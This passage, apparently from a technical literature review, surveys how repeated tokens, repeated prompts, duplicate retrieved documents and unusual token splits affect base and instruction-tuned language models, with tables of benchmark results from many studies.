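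To look for side effects, they ran five standard benchmarks before and after the edit. The changes in score, in percentage points, were:

| Benchmark | LLaMA-7B (base) | Llama-2-7B (base) | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 (tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +0.12 | +0.97 | −0.83 |
| HellaSwag | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.48 |
| TruthfulQA | −1.83 | +0.24 | −1.11 |
| WinoGrande | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.48 |
| AI2-ARC | +0.26 | −0.18 | −0.51 |

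Yona and colleagues call these changes negligible. That is fair for Llama-2-7B, but Mistral's scores fell slightly on all five tests, which suggests that the edit does some harm. The edit also leaves the cause in place, since the first attention layer still cannot distinguish a long run from a first token.

### Representational collapse

Long runs also make it hard for a model to distinguish prompts that differ only slightly. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compared a sequence with the same sequence plus one more copy of its last token. They proved that the final hidden states become arbitrarily similar as the sequences grow, and named this representational collapse. Once the difference is smaller than the computer's rounding error, the model must give both prompts the same answer. The proof assumes that the influence of position fades to zero with distance,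 which isn't strictly true of rotary encoding because its rotations don't shrink with distance.

If nothing precedes the run, it follows from Gu and colleagues' argument, without this assumption, that ten copies and eleven copies end in exactly the same hidden state, so the model cannot count them. With a prefix, the number of copies affects the hidden states by changing the prefix's share of attention. In the example with five prefix tokens, going from 100 copies to 101 lowers this share by 0.2 percentage points, while going from 1,000 to 1,001 lowers it by only 0.003 percentage points. Many models compute with bfloat16 numbers, which are spaced about 0.008 apart between 1 and 2, so differences this small are easily lost to rounding.

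In Gemma 7B, the difference between the two hidden states was close to the rounding limit after only about 50 repeated digits. Varied digits delayed the collapse. Adding a comma after every third digit kept the hidden states well apart because it broke up the run.

Barbero and colleagues also gave simple tasks to Gemini 1.5, an instruction-tuned model. One was to name the last digit of a long row of ones that ended in a zero. At about 300 digits, it began to answer "one". It did much better when the zero came first. Under the causal mask, information from an early token can reach the final hidden state by more routes. With five tokens and two layers, the first token's information can reach the last position through any of the five positions, while the last token's has only one route. When the task was to count the ones, the most common answer by far was 100. These failures fit the theory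 but do not prove it, because language models also struggle to count for other reasons, and the researchers could not inspect Gemini's hidden states.

The same averaging causes both collapse, in which two long prompts become indistinguishable from each other, and divergence, in which one long prompt becomes indistinguishable from a single word. Sinks normally counteract collapse. Barbero and colleagues found in 2025 that the hidden states of a long prompt in Gemma 7B stayed further apart with a start token than without one, and that this difference grew with prompt length. A run of one repeated token interferes with this protection when its tokens become sinks.

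### Does instruction tuning change the effect?

The proofs do not depend on how a model was trained, so they apply equally to base and instruction-tuned models. The limited experimental evidence is consistent with this. Yona and colleagues found sink neurons in two models of each type, and Gu and colleagues measured similar rates of attention sinks before and after tuning in most models. The two tuned models in the first table needed more repeats than the two base models, but they also belong to newer families, and no one has compared the number of repeats needed by base and tuned versions of the same model. Tuning may still affect sinks in general. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes sinks that are distinct from the one on the start token and have stronger effects after post-training.

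The visible result differs more between base and chat models. A base model that drifts from a run of repeats into an unrelated web page is still producing the kind of text it learned to produce, whereas a chat model that does so has lost the behaviour that tuning gave it. Nasr and colleagues found that gpt-3.5-turbo emitted memorised text about 150 times as often after diverging as when they asked it to continue random snippets of web text.

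They also checked whether tuning had removed the memorised text or only hidden it. They took the 1,000 longest passages that the chat model had leaked, cut the last 50 tokens from each, and gave the model the rest. It completed 3.5% of them correctly. The less heavily tuned gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which has no chat format, completed 75%. The text evidently came from pretraining and was still stored in the chat model, since that model had produced all of these passages after a long run of repeats.

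## When does repeating a whole prompt or passage help, and when does it harm?

Repeating one token hundreds of times can make a chatbot stop doing its task, but sending a whole prompt twice often improves its answers. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) sent seven chat models the entire prompt twice in a row, including the answer options and instructions. Users rarely write this way, so doubled prompts are probably rare in training data, although their tokens, attention mask and positions are ordinary.

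### Giving the prompt twice

When the prompt asked the models not to reason first, doubling it gave significantly better results in 47 of 70 tests and significantly worse results in none. The threshold for significance was lenient (p < 0.1), but chance alone would produce only about seven significant differences, split between gains and losses. The tests covered seven models (Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3) on five standard benchmarks and two custom tasks. Each model took ten tests because the three multiple-choice benchmarks were run twice, once with the question before the options and once with it after them.

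The likely cause is the causal mask. One of the custom tasks lists 50 names and then asks for the 25th. With the prompt doubled, its parts can attend to the following:

| Part of the doubled prompt | What its tokens can attend to |
|---|---|
| List, first copy | Earlier names |
| Question, first copy | The whole list |
| List, second copy | The whole list, the question, and earlier names in the second copy |
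| Question, second copy | Everything before it |

In an ordinary prompt, the model computes the hidden states of the names before it reaches the question, so they cannot depend on the question. When the prompt is repeated, each name in the second copy can attend to the question and to the names that come after it in the list. Its keys and values can then carry information relevant to the question, such as the name's place in the list. Repeating the prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy on this task from 21.33% to 97.33%. Leviathan and colleagues designed the task to show the effect, so such a large gain is not typical.

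Two other results support this explanation. The gains were larger when the options came before the question, so that a model given a single copy had to process the options before seeing the question. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help, so the extra length alone is not the cause. However, the researchers did not examine the models' attention.

Repetition helps much less when the model reasons before answering. In 28 tests with step-by-step reasoning, Leviathan and colleagues found that repetition helped in five, hurt in one and made no significant difference in 22. They point out that reasoning often begins by restating the request, which already creates a second copy. Similarly, in *Replay Before You Reply* (2026), repeating the question raised Qwen2.5-32B's average accuracy on five text benchmarks by 3.09 points when the prompt demanded a direct answer, but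 by only 0.67 points with default prompts. The gain also depends on the model. In *mmPISA-bench* (2026), a test in 43 languages, repetition helped a GPT model that answered without reasoning but did not help Claude Haiku.

*PARTREP* (2026) notes that repeating a whole prompt doubles the key-value cache and quadruples the computation for attention, and proposes repeating only selected tokens. Because a model can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, Leviathan and colleagues measured no extra delay except with the Claude models on very long prompts.

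All seven models in the experiment are instruction-tuned, so the results don't show whether base models benefit from a repeated prompt. A base model might continue the pattern and write a third copy of the prompt. In a chat template, the marker that opens the assistant's turn makes this less likely.

### Between two copies and hundreds

A long run of one token causes trouble because its copies come to resemble a token in first position. Varied text avoids this, as does a repeated word of several tokens, because the average of its different value vectors normally matches no single token's value. Two copies of a text also leave the start of the prompt with much of its usual share of attention, whereas several hundred copies could dilute that share to almost nothing.

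Less is known about the range in between. In *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) repeated a single noun up to 30 times and measured the model's probability for that noun as the next word, either directly after the repetitions or at the end of a new sentence. With the noun "river", for example, the first prompt would be "river river river", and the second would add "The word I keep thinking about is".

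Directly after the repeated nouns, the probability of another copy rose with the number of copies and levelled off at about 20. Wang tested this in three models. At the end of the new sentence, the probability usually rose at first and then fell. This second test covered 13 open models of up to 14 billion parameters, most of them base models. Four of the base models show the range of results:

| Model | Copies at peak | Probability at peak | Probability at 30 copies | Average drop per noun |
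|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3 | 0.223 | 0.065 | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | 0.134 | 0.106 | 46% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10 | 0.058 | 0.042 | 43% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 30 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 14% |

The last column averages the drop from each noun's own peak:

$$\text{drop} = \frac{P_{\text{peak}} - P_{30}}{P_{\text{peak}}}$$

This drop can never be negative, because the peak may be at 30 copies. SmolLM2-1.7B has a drop of 14% even though its average probability never falls. Wang emphasises that the drop is reliably above zero in all 13 models, but the average curves are better evidence, and 12 of the 13 turn down before 30 copies. The result also depends on the wording, since Qwen2.5-7B's average probability was still highest at 30 copies with each of four other sentences, such as "The topic was".

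In the four models that Wang examined more closely, the noun's probability was about 0.001 or lower when the prompt didn't contain it, so 30 copies still made the noun far more likely, though often less so than three or five copies did. The models also didn't attend less to the nouns when there were more copies. In Qwen2.5-7B, the repeated nouns' share of the last layer's attention rose from 6% with three copies to 29% with 30. Wang doesn't establish the mechanism but mentions attention sinks as one candidate.

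This study also compares a base model directly with its instruction-tuned version. The drop was larger in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct than in Qwen2.5-7B (55% against 46%), and this was true for all five sentences. However, the tuned model fell from a higher peak (0.209 against 0.134). The paper's tables give two different values for its probability at 30 copies, 0.155 and 0.115, but both are above the base model's 0.106. Both models received text without a chat template, so the format may have been less familiar to the tuned one.

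Repeating text can make a model more likely to copy it, which is harmful when the text is a mistake. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied small language models acting as agents that call software tools. When an error message quoted the failed call, so that the call appeared twice in the context, the model became about twice as likely to make the same call again. After the same call had failed twice, another repeat was about 28 times as likely as after one failure. Instructing the model not to repeat failed calls had no measurable effect. Replacing the text of the call with a description of the failure stopped exact repeats in every model when the most likely token was always chosen.

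### Repeating a claim without limit

Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* that the effect of adding more copies of a claim to a prompt fades, so even many copies may not change the model's answer. Their prompts ask a question, assert one answer many times ("C. a house is true.") and end with "Answer:".

The proof starts in the first layer, where every copy of a given token $j$ in the claim has the same value vector $v_j$. Under rotary encoding, the attention logit of each copy depends on its distance from the end of the prompt. It rises and falls as a sum of a fixed number of waves, so the average of its exponential over many copies settles at a constant $\mu_j$. As the number of copies grows, the output of an attention head at the end of the prompt approaches

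$$\frac{\sum_j \mu_j v_j}{\sum_j \mu_j}$$

where the sums run over the tokens of one copy. The number of copies doesn't appear in this expression. Going from 1,000 copies to 2,000 roughly doubles both the weighted sum of values and the total weight, so their ratio hardly changes. Late copies also leave the first layer with nearly the same hidden states as one another, so the argument carries over to the next layer and so on to the last. The proof assumes an unlimited context window and hidden states of bounded size.

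Whether the answer changes depends on where the final hidden state settles. Let $h$ be that state, and let $w_a$ and $w_b$ be the output vectors for the asserted answer and the model's original answer. The difference between their scores is

$$g = (w_a - w_b) \cdot h$$

Suppose $g$ is −3 without the claim. If repeating the claim makes $g$ approach a limit of −1, the model keeps its original answer however many copies are added. If the limit is +1, the model eventually switches answers.

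Taken literally, the proof also implies that the limit depends only on the claim and the final "Answer:", not on the question. The question has a fixed number of tokens, so its share of attention goes to zero as the number of copies grows, just as the prefix's share does when a single token is repeated after it. Hu and colleagues nevertheless call the limit query-dependent. That doesn't follow from the proof, though it may be a fair description at 1,000 copies, when the question can still receive some attention.

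They tested six models of up to 7 billion parameters, including Falcon3-7B-Base, Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Qwen3-4B. Their method estimates the limiting value of $g$ and uses its sign to predict whether the answer changes. Its predictions had an average accuracy of 80% to 86% for 500, 750 and 1,000 copies, whether the change was from right to wrong, from wrong to right or between two wrong answers. The estimate uses hidden states from a run with the same number of copies, so the result is more a check of the theory than a forecast.

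The test is also lopsided, because correct predictions that an answer would not change made up less than a tenth of the cases for five of the six models. This figure comes from comparing the paper's accuracy and F1 scores, and it assumes that F1 treats a change as the positive outcome and so ignores those predictions. The results are therefore weak evidence for the paper's most striking claim, that no amount of repetition will change some answers. The paper does not test any base model alongside its tuned version, so the results cannot show whether tuning makes answers easier or harder to change.

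These experiments leave large gaps. Leviathan and colleagues used at most three copies of a prompt, Wang 30 copies of a noun, and Hu and colleagues 1,000 copies of a short claim. None of them tested, for instance, 50 copies of a paragraph. Hu and colleagues also looked only at the next token, so a model might still drift off topic in a longer answer.

### Duplicate passages in search results

Repeated passages are common in systems that search for documents and put them in the prompt, because many websites copy the same text. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, tested what such copies do. They used 1,900 questions about invented events, which the models could not answer from memory, and gave four instruction-tuned models between one and five documents. Each document on its own contained enough information for GPT-4o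 to answer. The shares of correct answers were:

| Model | One document (%) | Five exact copies (%) | Five paraphrases (%) | Five different documents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 53.2 | 52.5 | 56.7 | 77.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.6 | 66.3 | 67.3 | 86.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.6 | 72.1 | 71.6 | 87.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 68.9 | 68.2 | 67.7 | 80.1 |

Exact copies made little difference. The smallest model gained three to four points with two or three copies but nothing with five, and the 3-billion-parameter model lost about three points with five. These results don't necessarily conflict with the benefits of prompt repetition, because the question appeared only once, after the documents. A second copy of a document could therefore attend to the first copy but not to the question.

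Different documents helped a great deal. Much of the gain may have come from the encyclopedia article that was always among the five documents, because such articles were the easiest to use. Llama-3.1-8B answered 84.6% of questions correctly with an encyclopedia article alone and 87.8% with five documents, though the two sets of questions differed somewhat. Ross and colleagues instead credit the variety of genres.

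Duplicating a passage can change other parts of a model's response even when the answer stays correct. In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) duplicated one retrieved passage, usually one that the model had reported using. Qwen-3 8B answered 58.5% of 200 questions correctly with or without the duplicate, compared with 28.5% when they removed the passage. GPT-5.2's accuracy on 100 questions went from 69% to 67%, a difference that could be due to chance. However, the duplicate somewhat changed which passages both models reported using or their stated confidence. In one case, Qwen-3 8B gave the same correct answer, but its stated confidence fell from 0.9 to 0.5.

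Duplicates matter more when documents disagree. Ross and colleagues cite two relevant studies. In work by Schuster, Gautam and Markert, verbatim repetition from a single source swayed models as strongly as agreement among several sources. In GroupQA, a study of controversial claims, paraphrases of one document changed a model's answer more readily than the same number of different documents. A false claim copied across many websites could therefore outweigh a correct one that appears only once.

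## Why can instruction-tuned models cope with wrongly split words when base models cannot?

A program can feed a prompt to a language model one letter at a time instead of in the usual tokens. Given the same text in this form, a good instruction-tuned model usually still answers sensibly, while a base model tends to write misspelled nonsense. Both seem to recognise most of the words, so the main difference is probably in how they respond. A base model continues the text in whatever style the text appears to have, whereas an instruction-tuned model has learned to reply in clean prose whatever the request looks like.

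### One text, many token sequences

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes (for English text, single characters) and joins neighbouring pieces according to a fixed list of merges. Developers derive this list from the most frequent pairs in a large corpus. If the list contains "a" + "t", followed later by "c" + "at", the word "cat" starts as three pieces, then becomes "c" and "at", and ends as one token. The merges always run in the same order, so the same text always gives the same tokens, which are called its canonical tokenization.

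The shorter pieces stay in the vocabulary, so a program can also supply the word in other ways:

| Tokens | Type of split |
|---|---|
| cat | canonical |
| c + at | non-canonical |
| ca + t | non-canonical (if "ca" is in the vocabulary) |
| c + a + t | non-canonical, character-level |

Any gap between two letters can be a token boundary, so a word of $n$ letters has up to $2^{n-1}$ splits, or 4 for "cat" and 128 for "probable". These numbers multiply across words, so ten words with 128 splits each have more than $10^{21}$ possible token sequences. A model is normally trained on only one of them. It has been trained on the fragments, because tokenizers also use them to spell rare words, but almost never on a common word built from them.

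### How much instruction-tuned models lose

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks, of which 11 were multiple-choice and 9 required a written answer. They split the prompts either at random, with every valid split of a token equally likely, or into single characters. Retention is the share of its normal score that a model keeps, averaged over the benchmarks:

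| Model | Retention, random splits (%) | Retention, single characters (%) | ARC-Easy accuracy, normal (%) | ARC-Easy accuracy, single characters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4 | 90.8 | 94.4 | 90.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7 | 79.4 | 91.3 | 69.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1 | 62.0 | 85.4 | 36.4 |

The models rank in the same order by retention as by normal accuracy, so stronger models seem to be more robust. Retention makes the weaker models look more robust than they are, because guessing earns points on multiple-choice tests. OLMo-2 keeps 43% of its score on ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, but only 19% of its lead over the 25% accuracy that guessing among four options would give.

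All three models kept slightly more of their score when they had to write out an answer than when they had to pick an option. Zheng and colleagues suspect this is because the models write in normal tokens even after a badly split prompt, so as the answer grows, more of the text they are continuing is in normal tokens.

Finer splits do more harm. The researchers varied the fineness by running the tokenizer but skipping each merge with a probability between 10% and 90%. They then grouped the results by the ratio of the token sequence's length to its normal length. Average retention fell as the sequences got longer, and this trend is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003).

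But instruction tuning doesn't guarantee robustness. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) also tested instruction-tuned models on ARC-Easy questions split into single-character tokens. Qwen2.5's accuracy fell by 2.3 percentage points at 7 billion parameters, 6.7 at 3 billion and 24.5 at 1.5 billion. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 fell from 83.5% to 25.1%, which is no better than guessing.

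### Splits that improve the answer

Some tasks go better with a different split from the tokenizer's own. Llama-3.1's tokenizer cuts long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 8492079913 becomes 849, 207, 991 and 3. Zheng and colleagues cut from the right, which gives 8, 492, 079 and 913. Each token then stands for units, thousands, millions or billions, as in numbers written with commas. With this split, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. Both splits use four tokens per number, so the gain comes from the position of the boundaries, not the sequence length.

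Splitting the text into single characters helped the same model on three other tasks. Its accuracy rose from 66.5% to 73.5% on counting letters, from 49.7% to 57.4% on finding words to fit an acronym, and from 68.6% to 82.9% on choosing the right description of a piece of code. The researchers picked these tasks because they expected spelling to matter, so the results don't show how often an unusual split helps in general.

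### How the words are rebuilt

Yang and colleagues found that tuned models given "c", "a" and "t" rebuild the word "cat" rather than working directly with the letters. At each layer, they compared the letters' hidden states with the input vectors of all tokens in the vocabulary. They counted a word's normal token as recovered if it was among the five closest matches at any position. On ARC-Easy, they recovered 97% of the tokens at the best layer in Gemma-2-9B, 70% in Llama-3.2-3B and 54% in Qwen2.5-7B.

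They then intervened to test whether the models use these rebuilt words. Removing the direction that represents a word from the hidden states of its letters lowered accuracy sharply when the removal began in early layers, but hardly at all when it began in late layers, apparently because the model has already used the word by then. Blocking attention among a word's letters in early layers also reduced both recovery and accuracy, but the mask also stopped each letter from attending to itself, which may have contributed to the drops.

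Rebuilding words is therefore part of how these models cope, but it does not explain why some cope better than others. Llama-3.2-3B recovered more tokens than Qwen2.5-7B, yet it lost 35.8 points on ARC-Easy while Qwen2.5-7B lost 2.3. The ability to rebuild words also does not seem to come from instruction tuning, since *From Tokens to Words* reported that the base model Llama-2-7B reassembles many split words too.

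### What base models do with the same input

A single wrong split usually has little effect on a base model. In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) took 20 sentences and tried every way of cutting one token in two, a total of 526 cuts. They measured how much each cut changed the probability that the base model OLMo-2-7B gave to a chosen continuation. The median cut lowered the probability by about 10%, and 39% of the cuts raised it, but the worst cut made the continuation 56 times less likely. As they made more cuts, up to 20 per sentence, the continuation became less likely on average in every sentence. How quickly this happened depended more on the sentence than on which tokens they cut.

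Splitting everything into characters has a much more visible effect. Zheng and colleagues followed two model families, OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, from the base model through each stage of tuning. They used open-ended requests, which they gave to the base models in a simple "Question: … Answer:" format. One request mentioned guests at home and asked for a recipe for canjeero, a flatbread. A base model replied with phrases such as "you enjoy haviin gauests at your hoome" and then got stuck repeating itself. The reply is useless as a recipe, but it does refer to the guests.

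To measure this, the researchers counted how many words in each answer belonged to a list of 10,000 common English words. The base models scored at most 0.317 out of 1, and at most 0.260 on a similar measure of grammar. Both scores rose sharply after tuning, and much of the improvement came at the first stage, supervised fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning may simply make models better at the task. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, tested OLMo-2-7B on short programming problems at successive stages of training. Success on both re-split and normal prompts jumped after supervised fine-tuning, and they conclude that robustness rises with general competence. Zheng and colleagues partly avoid this problem with a third measure, in which a judge model compared each model's answers to character-level prompts with its answers to normal prompts. General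 competence should improve both sets of answers, yet the tuned models still did better than the base models on this measure.

### What part of fine-tuning matters?

Zheng and colleagues next fine-tuned a small base model, Llama-3.2-1B, on a set of instructions and responses. It could then answer character-level prompts, with a spelling score of 0.786. They then repeated the training, changing one thing each time.

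The model remained robust to wrongly split words when the researchers trained it to predict the instruction as well as the response, as in pretraining. Its robustness therefore does not come from the usual practice of leaving the instruction out of the loss.

Replacing the special chat markers with "Question:" and "Answer:" also left the model robust to wrongly split words, so the markers aren't necessary. Base models had failed with this same template, so it doesn't work without instruction tuning.

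In the no-template condition, the researchers joined each instruction directly to its response, with nothing to mark the boundary. The spelling score fell to 0.07. The model had seen the same instructions and the same clean responses, so further training on such text is not enough. Without a marker, the model has no clear sign that the instruction is over and a different kind of text should begin.

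Finally, they kept the template but discarded the instructions. They cut each response in two and presented the first part as the user's turn and the second as the assistant's. The spelling score was 0.181, so the template alone is not enough either. In these data, the assistant's turn always continues the user's text in the same style, which a base model already does.

The model therefore needs both examples in which one kind of text follows another and a marker showing where the change happens. This teaches it that the style of the request does not determine the style of the reply. The evidence comes from one dataset and one model with a billion parameters, but the failures are large and consistent with one another.

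### Do the models take split words for misspellings?

This leaves open why a base model makes spelling mistakes in response to correctly spelled text. Zheng and colleagues propose that both base and instruction-tuned models recognise the words but mistake them for misspellings. This is plausible, because a typo usually breaks a common word into several unfamiliar pieces. A model trained on text with many typos could learn that a familiar word split into pieces is a sign of careless writing, and that more mistakes are likely to follow.

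A similar problem occurs in code. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) discusses a code model that wrote correct programs less often when the prompt contained subtle bugs, and the gap grew with model size. Buggy code is probably followed by more buggy code in the training data, so a model that predicts text well will add more bugs.

Zheng and colleagues ran two tests on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 common words:

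| Test | Base (%) | Instruction-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a word given in single characters | 90.8 | 92.0 |
| Say which of two words is misspelled | 48.2 | 55.8 |

The first test used a prompt with an example and an instruction to repeat each word and correct any typos. The base and instruction-tuned models did almost equally well, so the base model can evidently identify the words. It can also write a clean word after a badly split one when the prompt sets that pattern, which supports the idea that its usual failure is one of style. But the test covers only single words, and a model could pass it by assembling the letters without using the word's meaning.

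The second test paired a correctly spelled word, split into single characters, with a real misspelling in normal tokens, such as "farmer" and "farme". The tuned model scored 55.8% on 500 questions, where guessing would give 50%. Chance alone would produce a score that far from 50% only about once in a hundred tries, so the tuned model seems to have a slight ability to tell the two apart. Zheng and colleagues describe both the base and tuned models as performing at random and conclude that they take the split word for a misspelling, which is not quite right for the tuned model.

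A model would also score near 50% if it couldn't do the task at all or always chose the first option. The paper doesn't report a control that gives both words in normal tokens to check that the model can then find the misspelling. Neither test measures whether the base model imitates the supposed errors.

Some later evidence fits the misspelling account. Jain and colleagues compared the hidden states at the end of normal and re-split versions of a prompt. During OLMo-2-7B's pretraining, the average difference shrank in every layer they examined except the last, where it grew. Prompts with real typos showed the same pattern. This would be expected if a base model learned to interpret both kinds of altered text but its output remained sensitive to the alterations. Wolf and colleagues also found that training a tuned model to respond consistently to re-split prompts protected it against real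 misspellings, which the training did not include.

Other results are less favourable. Jain and colleagues placed a re-split copy of a passage before the normal one and told the model that the two were identical. The tuned OLMo-2-7B then predicted the second copy almost perfectly, with perplexity falling from about 12 to 1.06. Pretraining checkpoints benefited more as training went on, but their predictions stayed much less certain. Base models may therefore be worse than tuned ones at using a split text, or they may be predicting more fragments. The comparison with real typos is also awkward, because *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) found that tuned models often lose at least as many points to typos as base models do.

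It is fairly well established that tuning separates the style of the reply from the style of the request. The claim that the model processes split words like misspellings is a reasonable guess, but two tests on one model family, one without a control, are not enough to confirm it.

### Languages other than English

Most of these results are for English. Zheng and colleagues did test Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on two Chinese benchmarks, where single characters cost it only 2.0 and 3.6 points. In July 2026, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, reported a much broader test with 27 languages and six tasks. The average losses, as a share of the normal score, were:

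| Instruction-tuned model | Loss, random splits (%) | Loss, single characters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4 | 16.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9 | 20.9 |

Llama-3.1-8B lost about 12% with random splits in tests by Zheng and colleagues, half as much as in the multilingual study, though the tasks were different. In the multilingual study, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on science questions stayed close to normal in English however finely words were split, but fell considerably in Basque, Dutch and Hungarian. On a reading task, the loss from random splits shrank somewhat with model size, from 14.6% in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 to 10.8% in the 14-billion-parameter version. The study includes no base models, so it can't show whether tuning helps equally in every language.

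Ghosh and Jyothi link the differences to how finely the tokenizer already splits a language. Most English words get one token each, while words in many other languages need several. On individual English science questions, each additional token per word in the normal split was associated with about two-thirds lower odds of a correct answer after re-splitting. In Basque and Italian, the odds were only about 13% lower, so this factor explains much less there.

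How far a new split is from the model's usual one seems to matter more than how fine it is. Qwen's tokenizer already cuts languages such as Telugu almost into single characters, so the researchers left them out of the main comparison. Splitting Telugu questions fully into characters lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy only from 42.7% to 42.0%. Gemma-3-12B normally receives Telugu in larger pieces, and its accuracy fell from 44.8% to 36.0%.

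The harm could also come from prompt length alone. Ghosh and Jyothi tested this with unusual splits that were at most 5% longer than the normal ones and concluded that most of the loss remained. Their figures, apparently for Qwen3-8B, suggest that less of it remained. The average loss on science questions across 24 languages was about 3 points, compared with nearly 7 points for random splits of any length in the main test. Splits of nearly normal length also change fewer words, so this comparison can't separate the effect of length from the effect of how many words were changed.

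As a remedy, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 1,100 English science questions, each in 30 differently split copies. Average accuracy on re-split questions across all the languages rose from 71.8% to 74.8%, but accuracy on normal questions also rose, from 78.3% to 81.8%, and the relative loss from re-splitting stayed at about 8.6%. Fine-tuning on 30 identical copies of each question in normal tokens gave 73.7% on re-split questions, so varying the splits added only about one point.

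## When are instruction-tuned models more robust than base models, and when less?

Instruction-tuned models handle wrongly split words better than base models, but this advantage doesn't extend to every kind of altered input. They usually score higher on altered inputs, but whether they keep more of their normal score depends on the task, the model family and how researchers run the test. Their individual answers often seem less stable than a base model's. Studies disagree partly because researchers use "robustness" to mean different things.

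### Three meanings of robustness

Suppose a base model answers 60% of a set of questions correctly, and 48% when the questions contain typos. Its tuned version falls from 80% to 60%. The tuned model still scores higher on the questions with typos, but the base model has higher retention (48/60 is 80%, while 60/80 is 75%). The score matters more for choosing which model to use. Retention is more informative about how tuning changed the model's handling of typos.

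Neither number measures whether a model keeps giving the same answers. A model could score 80% on two wordings of a 100-question test even if 10 answers went from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. Stability across wordings is therefore a third kind of robustness. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) measured it with Llama 3 70B on a medical task and found that prompts with similar accuracy differed widely in how often a paraphrase changed the answer. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that a model can be stable when a question is paraphrased but unstable when its answer options are reordered.

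### Where tuned models do better

*Decoding-Level Taboo* (Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2026) interferes with the model's answer rather than the prompt. Whenever the model is about to start a new word, the software blocks the most likely token, so the model has to use the second most likely one and then continue from text it would not normally have written. Harsher versions block the top two, four or eight tokens. The software doesn't block tokens inside words, because doing so cut accuracy to between 1% and 5% in a trial.

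Base and tuned versions received the same prompts, with two solved examples, and the same program scored their answers. Retention here covers only the questions that a model answers correctly without interference. On GSM8K, retention was:

| Model | Base, top token blocked (%) | Tuned, top token blocked (%) | Tuned, top eight blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 48 | 30 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 15 | 45 | 16 |
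| Gemma-3-12B | 25 | 90 | 51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14 | 16 | about 5 |

In three of the four families, the tuned models did better even though the interference was more severe for them. Kamijo and colleagues measure its severity in bits:

$$\Delta S = \log_2 \frac{P(\text{preferred token})}{P(\text{token used instead})}$$

If a base model gives its first two choices probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, blocking the first choice and using the second lowers the log probability by 1 bit. If a tuned model is more certain and gives them 0.8 and 0.1, the drop is 3 bits. Tuning increased the average drop in Qwen, OLMo and Gemma but not in Llama.

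The exception for Llama does not hold at every size. With the top token blocked, the base version of Llama-3.1-70B kept 36% of its normal score and the tuned version kept 75%, although this test had only 100 questions. The advantage of tuned models also depends on the task. On TriviaQA's factual questions, base and tuned versions differed little in any family. Blocking the top token doesn't suit every test. In multiple-choice questions it blocks the answer letter itself, and in Python almost no program still worked, because nothing can replace a word such as "return".

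A few clumsy words in a base model's own answer may lead it to produce more, much as split words in a prompt do. Kamijo and colleagues did not test this, and it doesn't explain why tuning failed to help Llama-3.1-8B.

Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct was more robust than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when tokens were blocked, but less robust when a similar restriction was part of the prompt. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) instructed tuned models to avoid commas, the word "the" or bullet points, and used GPT-4o to compare their answers with unrestricted ones. On 80 varied questions from the benchmark MT-Bench, Qwen's answers became 40.5% less comprehensive and Llama's 17.2% less. The prompt test measured how complete the answers were and the blocked-token test measured whether they were correct, so neither ranking shows which model is more robust in general.

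Kodavali and Singh (2026), in *LANTERN*, tested a more ordinary kind of damage. They added typos to up to half the words in MMLU questions, and their models include four base models with their tuned versions. With half the words misspelled, the scores give these retention figures:

| Model | Base, normal (%) | Base, typos (%) | Base, retention (%) | Tuned, normal (%) | Tuned, typos (%) | Tuned, retention (%) |
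|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 49.59 | 44.56 | 89.9 | 56.87 | 52.29 | 91.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 61.75 | 58.33 | 94.5 | 50.22 | 43.63 | 86.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.44 | 57.69 | 90.9 | 68.02 | 60.89 | 89.5 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 59.14 | 52.71 | 89.1 | 59.63 | 53.90 | 90.4 |

The tuned model scores higher on misspelled questions in three of the four pairs but has higher retention in only two. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing does not change which model in each pair has higher retention. Except for Gemma-7B, the differences in retention are at most two points and could easily be noise. Llama-3.1-8B is an example of the conflict described above, since tuning raised its score on misspelled questions but slightly lowered its retention.

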